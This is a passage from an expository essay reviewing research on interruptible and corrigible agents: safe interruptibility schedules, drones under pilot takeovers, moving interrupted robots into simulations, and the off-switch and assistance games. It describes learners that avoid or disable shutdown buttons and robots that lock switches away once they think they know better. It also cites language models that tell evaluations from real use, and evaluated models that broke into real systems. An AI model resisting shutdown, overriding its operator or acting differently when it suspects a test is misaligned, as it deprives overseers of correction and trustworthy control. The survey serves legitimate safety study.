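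Their worked example has three states, and the operator can interrupt the robot only in y.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | a | 15 | y |
| x | b | −1 | x |
| y | a | 0.1 | z |
| y | b | 0.1 | x |
| z | a | −30 | z |
| z | b | 16 | y |

The best policy is to take a in y and b in z, which earns 16.1 points every two steps. Suppose a fault then makes z look like y. The robot enters z, mistakes it for y and takes a, which loses 30 points and leaves it in z. It will repeat this forever, and the operator can't stop it because it never returns to y.

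A robot that takes the other action on one step in fifty will leave z after 50 steps on average, and the operator can then interrupt it in y. But even when its sensors are working, it takes the wrong action in z one time in fifty, which reduces its average reward from 8.05 to about 7.7 points per step. If it deviated more than about once in thirty steps, going through x would become the better plan, because the risk of losing 30 points in z would outweigh the extra point available there.

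According to Åslund and colleagues, the more reliably a robot ends up following the best policy, the less likely it is to escape from a danger that the adversary has created. Orseau and Armstrong required the robot's own policy to become optimal in the limit, which implicitly reduces the chance of escape to zero.

Exploring forever is also a problem because a robot should never try some actions, such as driving off a cliff. Åslund and colleagues propose that the robot rank its actions by Q-value and, over time, stop choosing the lowest-ranked ones. When it doesn't take its top-ranked action, it should choose fairly evenly among the others that remain, so that an attacker who has prepared for its second choice doesn't gain much. But when the operator presses the button, the robot should obey with a probability that approaches 1.

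A reliable switch is easier to achieve if the robot keeps exploring. If it always has some chance of taking each action, the chance that it ignores a press can fall as 1/n, where n is the number of times it has visited a state. After 10,000 visits the robot would ignore about 0.01% of presses, compared with 1% under the 2016 schedule.

The ranking protects the robot only while the robot perceives its state correctly. In the example, b ranks last in y, so a robot that had stopped choosing b there would have lost its only way out when z began to look like y. The convergence proofs likewise cover only the period before the fault. The paper makes a good case against ending exploration, but it doesn't identify which random actions are safe for a robot that may be wrong about its state.

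### Policy gradients and a drone's memory

Engineers now often use policy-gradient methods, which Leike and colleagues had classed, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible without modification. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method. A drone had to reach its destination without hitting other aircraft, and sometimes a pilot or a safety system took over the steering.

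During a takeover, the drone's actor keeps proposing actions that the drone doesn't carry out. Conrad and colleagues excluded these steps when updating the actor, because the results came from someone else's steering. They continued to train the critic on the rewards the drone received.

This resembles the 2016 idea, but it would not by itself stop a robot from avoiding interruptions. Suppose a robot in the two-state world takes action a in s1, and the operator forces b in s2. Leaving out the forced step protects the robot's policy in s2, but the score for a in s1 still includes the low reward that followed, and the critic learns a low value for s2. As with ordinary Sarsa, the robot would learn to prefer staying in s1. To ignore interruptions as Safe Sarsa does, it would need a critic that estimates what it would earn if it could carry out its own choices.

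The drone experiment can't show whether PPO learns to avoid interruptions. In training, each takeover began at a random time regardless of what the drone was doing, so the drone could not make one less likely. Conrad and colleagues were interested in whether the drone flies safely after regaining control.

Conrad and colleagues' drones violate the theorem's requirement that the state representation include everything that matters. A drone tracks only the three nearest aircraft, its data are often out of date, and it cannot see its destination for 40 of every 45 steps. It therefore relies on a memory, which keeps updating while someone else is steering. Conrad and colleagues copied the memory of an interrupted drone into one that had flown the same mission undisturbed, and left its position unchanged. Collisions rose by 4.6%, so the altered memory was harmful even without a change of course.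 They also simulated each mission with and without interruptions. In about 48% of these pairs, the drone succeeded when undisturbed but failed after one interruption of twenty steps. With four interruptions of five steps each, this happened in about 30% of pairs. Erasing the memory after an interruption made collisions more frequent.

It helped to tell the drone, at each step, which action it had last proposed and whether someone had overridden it. With the best of three network designs, collisions after a takeover fell by 74%. In a small test with a human operator, the share of flight pairs in which only the interrupted flight failed dropped from about 65% to between 21% and 25%. The simulations were two-dimensional and only one person took part, so these figures are weak evidence about real aircraft.

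With this remedy, the drone knows when it has been interrupted, which other designers might prefer to hide from it. Safe interruptibility protects the policy that a robot learns, but an interruption can also disturb the memory that the policy relies on, and the drone needs to know about the interruption to correct for it. A robot that registers every override can also more easily learn what leads to one. Conrad and colleagues didn't test drones that could influence the takeovers during training, which would show whether this is a real danger.

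Two other papers from 2026 use similar terms for different aims. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) calls a web agent interruptible if it can adapt to new instructions mid-task, and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies robots that are deliberately trained to avoid an expert's corrections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning and cannot be tampered with by the agent. Such a mechanism would have kept Riedl's robot from disabling its button, but it would not have changed the behaviour of the robot in the two-state world, which never touched a switch and instead stayed away from the place where people used one.

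## Moving an interrupted robot into a simulation

Even if a robot cannot tamper with its switch, it loses reward when someone uses the switch, so it may learn to stay away from the people who do. Riedl and Harrison proposed a remedy in 2017 and revised it in 2018. While the operator is in control, the robot goes on working in a simulation of its surroundings, so it does not experience the loss.

### One robot, two bodies

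When the operator presses the button, the control software replaces the data from the robot's sensors with simulated data and sends the robot's commands to a simulated body. The operator can then drive the real body wherever she likes.

Suppose the warehouse robot is about to put a box on the packing table when the operator takes over to move the robot out of a forklift's way. In the simulation, the robot puts the box down, earns its 10 points and goes to fetch another, while in the warehouse it is backing into a side aisle with the box still in its gripper.

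Like the correction in utility indifference, the simulation gives the robot roughly what it would have earned without a stop. But nobody has to calculate the amount, and the robot doesn't need a utility function that engineers can edit. The button can also work every time it is pressed, from the first day, whereas under Orseau and Armstrong's schedule the robot ignores some presses so that it can explore.

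When someone presses the button in Riedl's grid world, the robot's true position moves away from the goal, but the position in its state stays on the goal cell, where it keeps earning 10 points per step. The robot's state also records the press, but the press doesn't affect its reward. If the robot happens to disable the button while exploring, it wastes steps, just as a robot that was never interrupted would.

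### The two-phase return

The robot must eventually get its real body back, and returning it immediately would let the robot learn part of the loss. Suppose the operator leaves the body three cells from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, working on the goal cell has a Q-value of 1,000, and the best action three cells away has a Q-value of about 967. The robot works on the simulated goal, earns 10 points, and is then three cells away. The new estimate for working on the goal cell is 10 + 0.99 × 967 = 967, so with a learning rate of 0.5 its Q-value falls from 1,000 to about 984. The robot then loses a point for each step back to the goal.

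That entry describes working on the goal while someone is pressing the button. Over many trials, its lower value makes the detour to disable the button look better, as it did for Riedl's robot without a simulation. The interruption affects learning less here, because the simulation hides the takeover itself and the robot sees only the walk back.

Riedl and Harrison therefore return control of the body in two phases. When the operator releases control, the software copies the robot and puts the copy in control of the real body. The copy follows the policy learned so far but cannot update its Q-values, and it steers the body back to the highest-reward state the robot has observed. The original stays in the simulation, where it continues to receive rewards and learn.

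The second phase begins when the body reaches that state. The software deletes the copy and reconnects the original to the real sensors and motors. In the grid world, the original was on the simulated goal cell and is now on the real one, so the new evidence is 10 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,000 and the entry doesn't change. Only the deleted copy experienced the walk back, and the copy learned nothing from the walk.

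### Results in the grid world

With the full procedure, the robot recorded 9,967 points per trial, the same as if nobody had ever used the button, and never learned to disable it. Its real body spent 263 of the 1,000 steps under remote control away from the goal or on the way back. Each of those steps was worth −1 point and each of the others 10, so the body's actual work was worth only about 7,100 points. The interruptions caused the difference of about 2,900 points, a loss to the operator that did not appear in the robot's recorded score.

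Riedl and Harrison then removed the two-phase return, so the robot regained its body as soon as the operator let go. Its total fell to 9,758 points, equivalent to 19 more steps away from the goal. It still didn't disable the button in 10,000 trials with 50 presses each, although they point out that it could have earned more by disabling it.

This is a little surprising, because the robot was losing 209 points per trial and the detour to the button loses it only 22. But the robot loses those 22 points at once and recovers the 209 gradually, and it discounts later rewards. If the losses are spread evenly and the discount factor is 0.99, walking straight to the goal is worth about 947 points and taking the detour about 946. These values are so close that losing slightly fewer points on the detour could change the robot's choice.

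Riedl and Harrison found such a case. They moved the button by one cell, adjusted the operator's route, and stopped subtracting points for steps away from the goal. Without the two-phase return, the robot disabled the button every time and earned 9,970 points. That total allows for only three steps away from the goal, so disabling the button must have lost the robot very few points. With the two-phase return, the robot left the button alone in this layout too.

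They explain the result by the distance between the button and the goal. Q-learning passes some of the goal's value to nearby cells, whereas the values of cells on a longer route also reflect the unrewarded steps back. Whatever the exact cause, a small change in the floor plan produced resistance, so a designer who tested only the original layout would have wrongly concluded that an immediate return was safe.

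The success of the full procedure is less informative, because a robot that already experiences the highest possible reward has nothing to gain from the button, and the procedure guarantees that reward when the world has one goal and the simulation is perfect. Riedl and Harrison say they have not proved that a Q-learner can never learn to disable the button under their method. They also call for tests in visually complex worlds, where the robot would need machine vision and could not keep its Q-values in a table.

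### What the method assumes

The simulation must be as difficult as reality. If the robot earned more points in the simulation, it would have a reason to provoke interruptions, and if it earned fewer, it would have a reason to prevent them. The match doesn't have to be exact. In the original grid world, if interruptions take up eight of every twenty steps, the detour to disable the switch earns the robot more only when simulated work earns less than about 9.45 points per step instead of 10. A robot that lost fewer points by disabling its switch would react to a smaller difference.

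The robot must also be unable to inspect or change the wiring and code that redirect its data. Riedl and Harrison offer no guarantee for systems that can do either, such as the language model that controlled Palisade's robot dog.

The copy has to find its way back using the policy the robot has learned so far. In a half-trained table, moving right might have the highest value in one cell and moving left the highest in the next. A learning robot would eventually leave this loop, because each wasted step lowers the values involved, but the copy cannot learn and might go back and forth forever. Riedl and Harrison therefore assume that interruptions are rare enough for the robot to explore a good deal before anyone needs the button. This assumption fits poorly with their own argument that unfinished learning is one reason to have a button.

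The robot also does not learn what it did wrong. If the operator stopped it because it was driving too close to a colleague, the copy may drive just as close to him when it returns. Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, ask what would prevent a system from repeatedly returning to the point where someone interrupted it. This method would not prevent that unless the engineers changed the reward in the meantime.

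### Who notices a jump?

In the grid world, the robot is in the same place before and after the software reconnects it, but in a warehouse, the simulated robot may be at the east packing table when its real body arrives at the west one. This difference in position may matter, depending on whether the robot is model-free or model-based.

A model-free robot has no way to detect that the jump, which takes it across a building in one step, is physically impossible. Q-learning uses only the reward and the best Q-value in the new state, so if the two tables are equally valuable, the update is the same as if the robot had stayed where it was.

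A model-based robot would have predicted that it would still be at the east table, with the pile of boxes it built in the simulation. Instead, it has jumped to another place and the pile is smaller. After enough interruptions, it could learn that such surprises follow a press of the button. That knowledge doesn't give it a reason to resist, since a surprise doesn't reduce its reward. But a robot that can predict the jumps may also learn that boxes it piles up in the simulation don't end up on the real table, which is a loss if its goal is to have boxes there.

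The method therefore works best for robots that have little need for it. For a Q-learner in the grid world, the engineers could probably skip the simulation and pause the learning program during the takeover, let the copy bring the body back to where it was, and then resume. The learner would go from the goal cell to the goal cell with no loss in between. A simulation becomes useful when the robot has a clock or predicts that its surroundings will keep changing, but such a robot is also more likely to detect a flaw in the simulation.

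### How realistic robot simulators are

A warehouse is harder to simulate perfectly than a grid world. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), no simulator is perfect. Most treat objects as rigid and simplify friction and contact, so a grip that holds in the simulation may slip in reality. Few model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and with age. Simulators usually represent people as simple agents that move in fixed patterns. A robot can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors, and because an interrupted robot keeps learning in the simulation, it could bring that behavior back to the warehouse.

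Many robots work well despite these gaps. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real legged robots without further training, while handling objects is harder and typically requires some real data. But a robot can transfer its skills even if it can tell simulation from reality. Aljalbout and colleagues say that an exact replica of reality is not practically achievable, and that transfer doesn't require one because a robust policy tolerates the differences. Riedl and Harrison's method, however, requires that the robot not detect the differences, or at least not lose reward because of them.

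Simulators built from scans of real rooms come closer. *PolaRiS* (2025) and *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reconstruct scenes with Gaussian splatting, a technique for rendering photorealistic views, and report strong correlations between robots' performance in simulation and in reality. A strong correlation helps in choosing the better of two policies, but it doesn't show that the simulation is as hard as reality. The correlation would still be perfect if every policy succeeded exactly ten percentage points more often in the simulation.

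*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports the most troubling result for the method, which is that the policies that performed well had learned to distinguish simulation from reality. The policies were trained to make a robot arm push a T-shaped block into position by imitating real and simulated demonstrations. With 50 real demonstrations alone, the arm succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, and with the best mixture of real and simulated demonstrations it succeeded in 19.

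Telling the two worlds apart helped the policies, because the physics differed and the block needed different pushes in each. Making the simulated images match perfectly reduced performance, since the policies could no longer detect which physics applied, and giving them a label for the environment improved it. Telling the worlds apart would also help a robot that Riedl and Harrison's software moves back and forth, wherever the simulated physics is wrong, so ordinary training may teach the robot to do so. However, nobody interrupted Wei and colleagues' arm, and it learned from demonstrations instead of reward.

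Engineers can also train a program to distinguish real data from simulated data. *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) trains such a program, called a discriminator, on a four-legged robot's internal movement data, and adjusts the simulator until its samples score as more real. The same technique could help designers check whether a robot would notice being moved into a simulation before relying on the switch, although the robot might still notice a difference that the discriminator misses.

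### Language models that recognise tests

Researchers have also measured whether language models can tell an evaluation from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 of them from tests, and asked whether each was a test. A model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families. The paper also cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which a model acted as an agent, which is closer to a robot's situation.

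Other researchers examined the models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in each of six models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers fifteen models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and finds that the ability to tell the two apart grows with model size.

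None of these models was in a simulated warehouse. A model may recognise a test question because it reads like an exam, but a simulated aisle has no such wording. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can tell tests from real use when asked may never consider the question unprompted. They also found that every model rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, so the scores partly reflect the models' response to writing style. Models that recognise a test don't necessarily change their behaviour either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that detection and changes in behaviour can diverge substantially.

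Still, the results make it hard to assume that a capable system will never notice. A robot also gets far more chances to notice than these models did, because it spends many steps in the simulation at every interruption. A clue that is inconclusive the first time may become reliable after fifty interruptions.

A robot can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that were told they were in a simulation without internet access but were in fact connected to the internet. They took real organisations' systems for part of the exercise and broke into them. One model suspected that its surroundings were real but then convinced itself otherwise, while another concluded that its target was real and stopped. These were isolated incidents and involved no robot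 or off switch. But a robot that knows it sometimes works in a simulation could make the same mistake in the warehouse and treat a person in its path as simulated.

### The objection to deceiving the robot

Riedl and Harrison's method depends on deceiving the robot, so it could fail if the robot finds out. Arnold and Scheutz call the result "not so much a shutdown as an exile". They say the designers must keep the system from detecting the diversion at all, because even a slight effect on its future reward might lead it to resist. Armstrong had earlier rejected using false beliefs to control a machine, partly because their effects on a very capable one are unpredictable.

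The grid world shows that this objection overstates how fragile the method is. The state of Riedl's robot included whether someone was pressing the button, which was a perfect signal of when the robot was in the simulation. The robot didn't resist, because the signal never predicted a loss. Even a small loss would not have justified the detour. The objection is stronger for more capable robots, which can find easier ways to resist and can work out what the simulation conceals.

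Arnold and Scheutz's main criticism is that the operator may press the button too late, when the system is already doing harm. They do not object to the deception itself, and their own proposal also depends on concealment. They would copy the robot's software at intervals and put the copy through ethically difficult situations in a simulation while the original keeps working. If the copy fails, a separate system shuts the original down. This could catch a rescue robot that has learned to injure people so that it can report more casualties, perhaps before anyone would have thought to press a button. But the copy must not notice the test, or it might behave well only during the test, like the Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions when they detected an inspection. The evidence on language models is therefore a more direct objection to this proposal than to Riedl and Harrison's, where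 noticing the simulation is harmless as long as the robot loses nothing by being in it.

Arnold and Scheutz thought game engines were already realistic enough to test some robots completely before deployment, with almost no adaptation afterwards. Aljalbout and colleagues' survey suggests this was too optimistic, at least for robots that handle objects or work around people.

Riedl and Harrison's proposal has the advantage of giving the operator immediate control of the real body, and the deception lasts only until the body has returned. "Deception" is also a loose word in the case of a simple Q-learner, which has no beliefs about where its data come from. Engineers could even tell a more capable robot about the simulation if it wanted only a high reward signal and the simulation gave as much reward as the warehouse. Secrecy matters for a robot that wants boxes on the real packing table. If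 it found out, it would consider its simulated deliveries worthless and would have the same reason to prevent an interruption as a robot without a simulation.

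## A robot that is unsure what people want

Riedl and Harrison's robot leaves its switch alone because the software hides the reward it would lose if the switch were pressed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a robot that knows what the switch does and still has a reason to keep it working. Their robot tries to do what the operator wants but is unsure what that is, so it takes a press as evidence that its plan was bad for her. It therefore defers, letting her decide because it expects her decision to be better than its own.

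### Sharing a reward that only one side knows

The off-switch game grew out of a more general framework. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches somebody act and works out which rewards would explain the behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using this method to give a robot its goals. First, a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring them some. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, although someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

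"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) proposes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the person teaches the robot what θ is, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as a goal. Later papers often call this an assistance game.

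In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if the robot expects her to make whatever is worth most to her immediately, it learns from two staples only that θ is below 0.5, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 at first, but the robot learns that she values the two items about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, or about 4 more than the 90 staples.

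Once the human has finished demonstrating, the robot can learn nothing more about θ, the parameters that describe what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's best policy is to act as if θ were equal to its mean under the robot's beliefs. The robot may still be unsure about θ, but how unsure it is around that mean no longer affects what it does.

### The three moves

In the off-switch game, the robot has a plan, such as moving a stack of boxes to another aisle. The plan is worth U to the operator, and U may be negative. She can't write down her preferences well enough to program them into the robot, but she can judge this plan. The robot has only a probability for each possible value of U. It moves first and has three options:

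- It can act, which means carrying out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the switch.
- It can wait, which means announcing the plan and letting her either press the switch or allow the plan to go ahead.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

| The robot's move | She would press the switch | She would not press it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
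| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot receives the same payoff as the operator. If she is perfectly rational, she presses the switch when U is negative and allows the plan otherwise, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. Acting yields U and switching off yields 0, so waiting is never worse than either.

This is the first half of the theorem. For the second half, suppose the robot thinks that the plan might be good and might be bad. Waiting is better than acting if the plan is bad, and better than switching off if it is good. Since the robot gives both cases some probability, waiting has a strictly higher expected value than either alternative. The robot leaves its switch alone, and it has no reason to switch itself off either. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

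Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting.

Suppose the robot gives its plan a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to the operator and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the operator blocks the plan whenever it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than acting, which is the better of the other two options.

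The theorem holds even if the robot is almost certain that its plan is good. If the robot is completely certain and the operator never makes a mistake, waiting is only as good as the better alternative, so the robot has no reason to keep the switch or to disable it. If the operator might make a mistake, waiting is worse.

### A press that carries no information

The robot no longer has a reason to wait if it regards a press of the off switch as a random event. Suppose it believes the operator will allow the plan half the time, whatever the plan is worth. If the plan has an expected value of 2, waiting is worth 1, so the robot does better to act. If the expected value is −2, waiting is worth −1, so the robot does better to switch itself off, which is worth 0.

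If she allows every plan with the same probability r, waiting is worth r times the plan's expected value. This lies between 0, which the robot gets by switching off, and the full expected value, which it gets by acting, so waiting can at best match the better of those two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to utility indifference.

Riedl's Q-learner was in the same position, because its learning did not connect a press with whether standing on the goal was a good idea.

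### Operators who make mistakes

Real operators sometimes press the switch when the plan is good, or allow it when it is bad. Suppose the operator judges the plan correctly with probability p, whichever kind it is. In the example, the plan is good with probability 0.6 and she then allows it with probability p. It is bad with probability 0.4, and she lets it through with probability 1 − p. Waiting is therefore worth

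0.6 · p · 10 − 0.4 · (1 − p) · 10 = 10p − 4

Waiting is worth more than the 2 points from acting only if p exceeds 0.6. Suppose the robot learns more about the operator and becomes 95% confident that the plan is good. Acting is then worth 9 and waiting is worth 10p − 0.5, so the robot waits only if p exceeds 0.95. In this example, the accuracy above which the robot waits for the operator always equals the robot's own confidence.

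| Robot's confidence in the plan | Acting | Waiting for a perfect operator | Accuracy the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | above 60% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | above 80% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | above 95% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | above 99% |

The robot therefore defers less as it learns, even if the operator stays the same. An operator who is right nine times out of ten can stop the robot at first but not later. If the robot is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident, ignoring her serves her better than obeying her. But a bystander who sees the robot ignore her cannot easily tell whether its confidence is justified.

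Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where nobody would want the robot to defer. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". The car is nearly certain what it should do, and a toddler is a poor judge of its driving. They add that the argument is about the toddler's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult passenger with a physical disability.

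People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, the paper introduces a noisily rational operator, who allows a plan with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

β measures how unreliable the operator is. At 0 she never errs, and when β is very large she chooses almost at random. With β at 10, she is right 73% of the time about a plan worth 10 or −10, but only 52% of the time about one worth 1 or −1. In the worked example, a robot with 60% confidence waits for the operator if her β is below about 25, while a robot with 95% confidence waits only if it is below about 3.4.

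For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the advantage of waiting as

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is how steeply her probability of allowing the plan rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her being more likely to allow the plan when its value is higher, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the expected loss if she overruled the robot at random. If her decisions have nothing to do with the plan's value, π′ is 0 and the robot never gains by waiting.

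When Δ is negative, the robot does not defer to the human. It acts without asking if it expects the plan to be good, and switches itself off if it expects the plan to be bad. Failing to defer is therefore dangerous only when the robot expects the plan to be good.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the operator communicates her preferences and the robot estimates them with a machine-learning model. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, so the paper warns against models that fail to represent uncertainty. Uncertainty is not enough, however, since the robot in the table is still uncertain at 95% and ignores an operator who is right 90% of the time.

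### The value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never makes a decision worse on average, provided that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. The decision-maker can still choose what it would have chosen without the information, and it will choose something else only if that now looks better. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the operator's decision whether U is positive or negative.

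Neth (2025) tests this comparison in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, using an example of Stuart Russell's. Rob, a software assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

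Asking is only half a point better than booking the hotel without asking, and a small chance of mishearing Alice can remove that advantage. Neth imagines a noisy line on which Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no" or the reverse. If this happens with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than the 40 points from booking without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. Even if Alice is perfectly rational, Rob would book without asking if it misheard one answer in fifty.

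Neth also doubts that robots will meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Designers might want a robot to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or to use ranges of probabilities when it lacks the data for exact ones. Such a robot can have reason to refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. Revising beliefs correctly is computationally intractable in general. A sophisticated robot would know that it might revise its beliefs wrongly, so it might sometimes prefer not to learn.

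Neth's doubts have less force against the simplest version of the off-switch game. When the operator is perfectly rational and her decision is final, waiting is at least as good as acting, no matter how good or bad the plan is, so a very cautious robot should wait too. The robot also doesn't need to revise its beliefs, because she makes the decision. The doubts matter more when the operator can err, or when the robot has to interpret her answer and then decide for itself, as it would in most real settings.

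### How much uncertainty a useful robot should keep

A robot can't choose which plan to propose without some idea of what the operator wants. Designers therefore shouldn't make it as uncertain as possible, even if uncertainty makes it defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who programs a robot for a customer she has not met. She knows roughly how customers' preferences vary, and the robot will receive a noisy indication of what this customer wants. In their calculations, programming the robot to trust that indication less than it deserves gives it a stronger incentive to wait but makes it less valuable to the customer. The robot is most valuable when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies, and the loss from excess uncertainty grows faster when it has more plans to choose from.

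Suppose, for example, that one of two plans is worth 10 to the operator and the other −10, and the evidence points to the good one 60% of the time. A robot that follows the evidence and waits for approval is worth 6 to a perfect operator, because she blocks every bad plan. Without waiting, it would be worth 2 on average, so waiting adds 4. A robot that ignores the evidence proposes the good plan only half the time. Waiting then adds 5 instead of 4, but the robot's value to her falls from 6 to 5. If there were ten plans, only one of them good, and the evidence still picked it out 60% of the time, ignoring the evidence would reduce the robot's value from 6 to 1.

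Designers therefore have to set the robot's uncertainty accurately. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but raising its uncertainty just for safety makes it less useful.

### What the robot must have been given

The robot in the off-switch game already has the operator's good as its goal. Riedl's Q-learner does not, because it does not represent the possibility that its reward might misrepresent what somebody wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls giving a robot such a goal "a difficult open problem" in its own right and proposes a method that works with any goal.

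The robot also has to believe that when the operator presses the switch, she is judging its plan by what she wants. Detecting or even predicting the press is not enough. The robot's beliefs about her wishes must also give some probability to the plan being bad, since otherwise it gains nothing by asking her.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog essay, raises the question of how anyone would build uncertainty about a person's goals into a modern system. Developers train neural networks by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, and this process has no obvious place for such uncertainty. Russell replied that this is a problem only for systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program. He pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that also uses an old-fashioned search through possible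 moves. Yudkowsky conceded that engineers can train some systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments. But he said they don't know how to make such a system pursue goals about objects in the world, as opposed to the images it receives from a camera.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach to solving assistance games. AssistanceZero helped effectively in the building game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. This weakens the claim that nobody can make a neural network play an assistance game at all, though Minecraft is still the kind of artificial environment Yudkowsky had in mind.

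### When the game continues

In the off-switch game, a robot that is shut down loses only the chance to carry out one plan, but a real robot would also lose its later opportunities. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two plans. The robot proposes one of them, and the operator tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that this plan is bad, but it has 99 rounds left and knows nothing yet about the other plan. Its best option is to stay on, do nothing for a round, and then propose the other plan.

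The problem arises because the operator can only say "go ahead" or "switch off". Letting her also say "wait", meaning that the robot should drop this plan but stay on, removes the problem. She will say "wait" whenever another plan might be worth hearing. The robot can then infer from an order to switch off that it has nothing useful left to propose, so it has no reason to disobey.

Asking also takes up the operator's time. A household robot that asked for permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be too annoying to use. In the worked example, a perfect answer is worth 0.5 points when the robot is 95% confident. If the bother of answering outweighs that gain, the robot serves the operator better by acting without asking.

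The post argues that these failures are fairly mild, because a robot that stays on when told to switch off typically pauses or asks again and is unlikely to carry out the plan she has just rejected. This is reassuring as long as the robot still believes her answers are informative.

### A robot with nothing left to learn

In the 2017 version of the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their model is limited because the operator's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to using uncertainty to keep a robot under control.

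Suppose the warehouse robot thinks the operator is equally likely to want the shelves sorted by size, colour or date. Sorting them the right way is worth 10, and the wrong way is worth 0. The robot starts sorting by size and sees her walk towards the off switch, so it rules out size. Sorting by colour or date would now be worth 5 on average. If the robot lets her switch it off, she will sort the shelves herself, less thoroughly, which is worth 7. Of these options, the robot prefers to be switched off.

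But it can also lock the switch away, search her old records until it knows which order she wants, and then sort the shelves. If the search lowers its score by 1 point, this option is worth 9, so the robot resists. It does so because it is still unsure which order she wants and expects to find out without her.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot's uncertainty impossible to resolve. Arbital argues that this would remove the robot's reason to wait, because if nothing it could observe carried information about what the operator wants, her pressing the switch would not either. A robot that expects no further evidence also acts on its average estimate, as in the office-supplies example, so it behaves like a robot with a fixed goal.

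The loss of deference may be harmless if the robot has learned what the operator wants. In the one-round game, a fully informed robot with a perfectly rational operator is indifferent between acting and waiting, so it has no incentive to disable the switch. The danger is that the robot may finish learning and be wrong. Perhaps the operator was walking towards the switch because she wants the shelves left empty for a fire inspection, and the designers never included that possibility. The robot could not then find the right answer by searching her records. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the reward model can remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands.

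### Russell's replies

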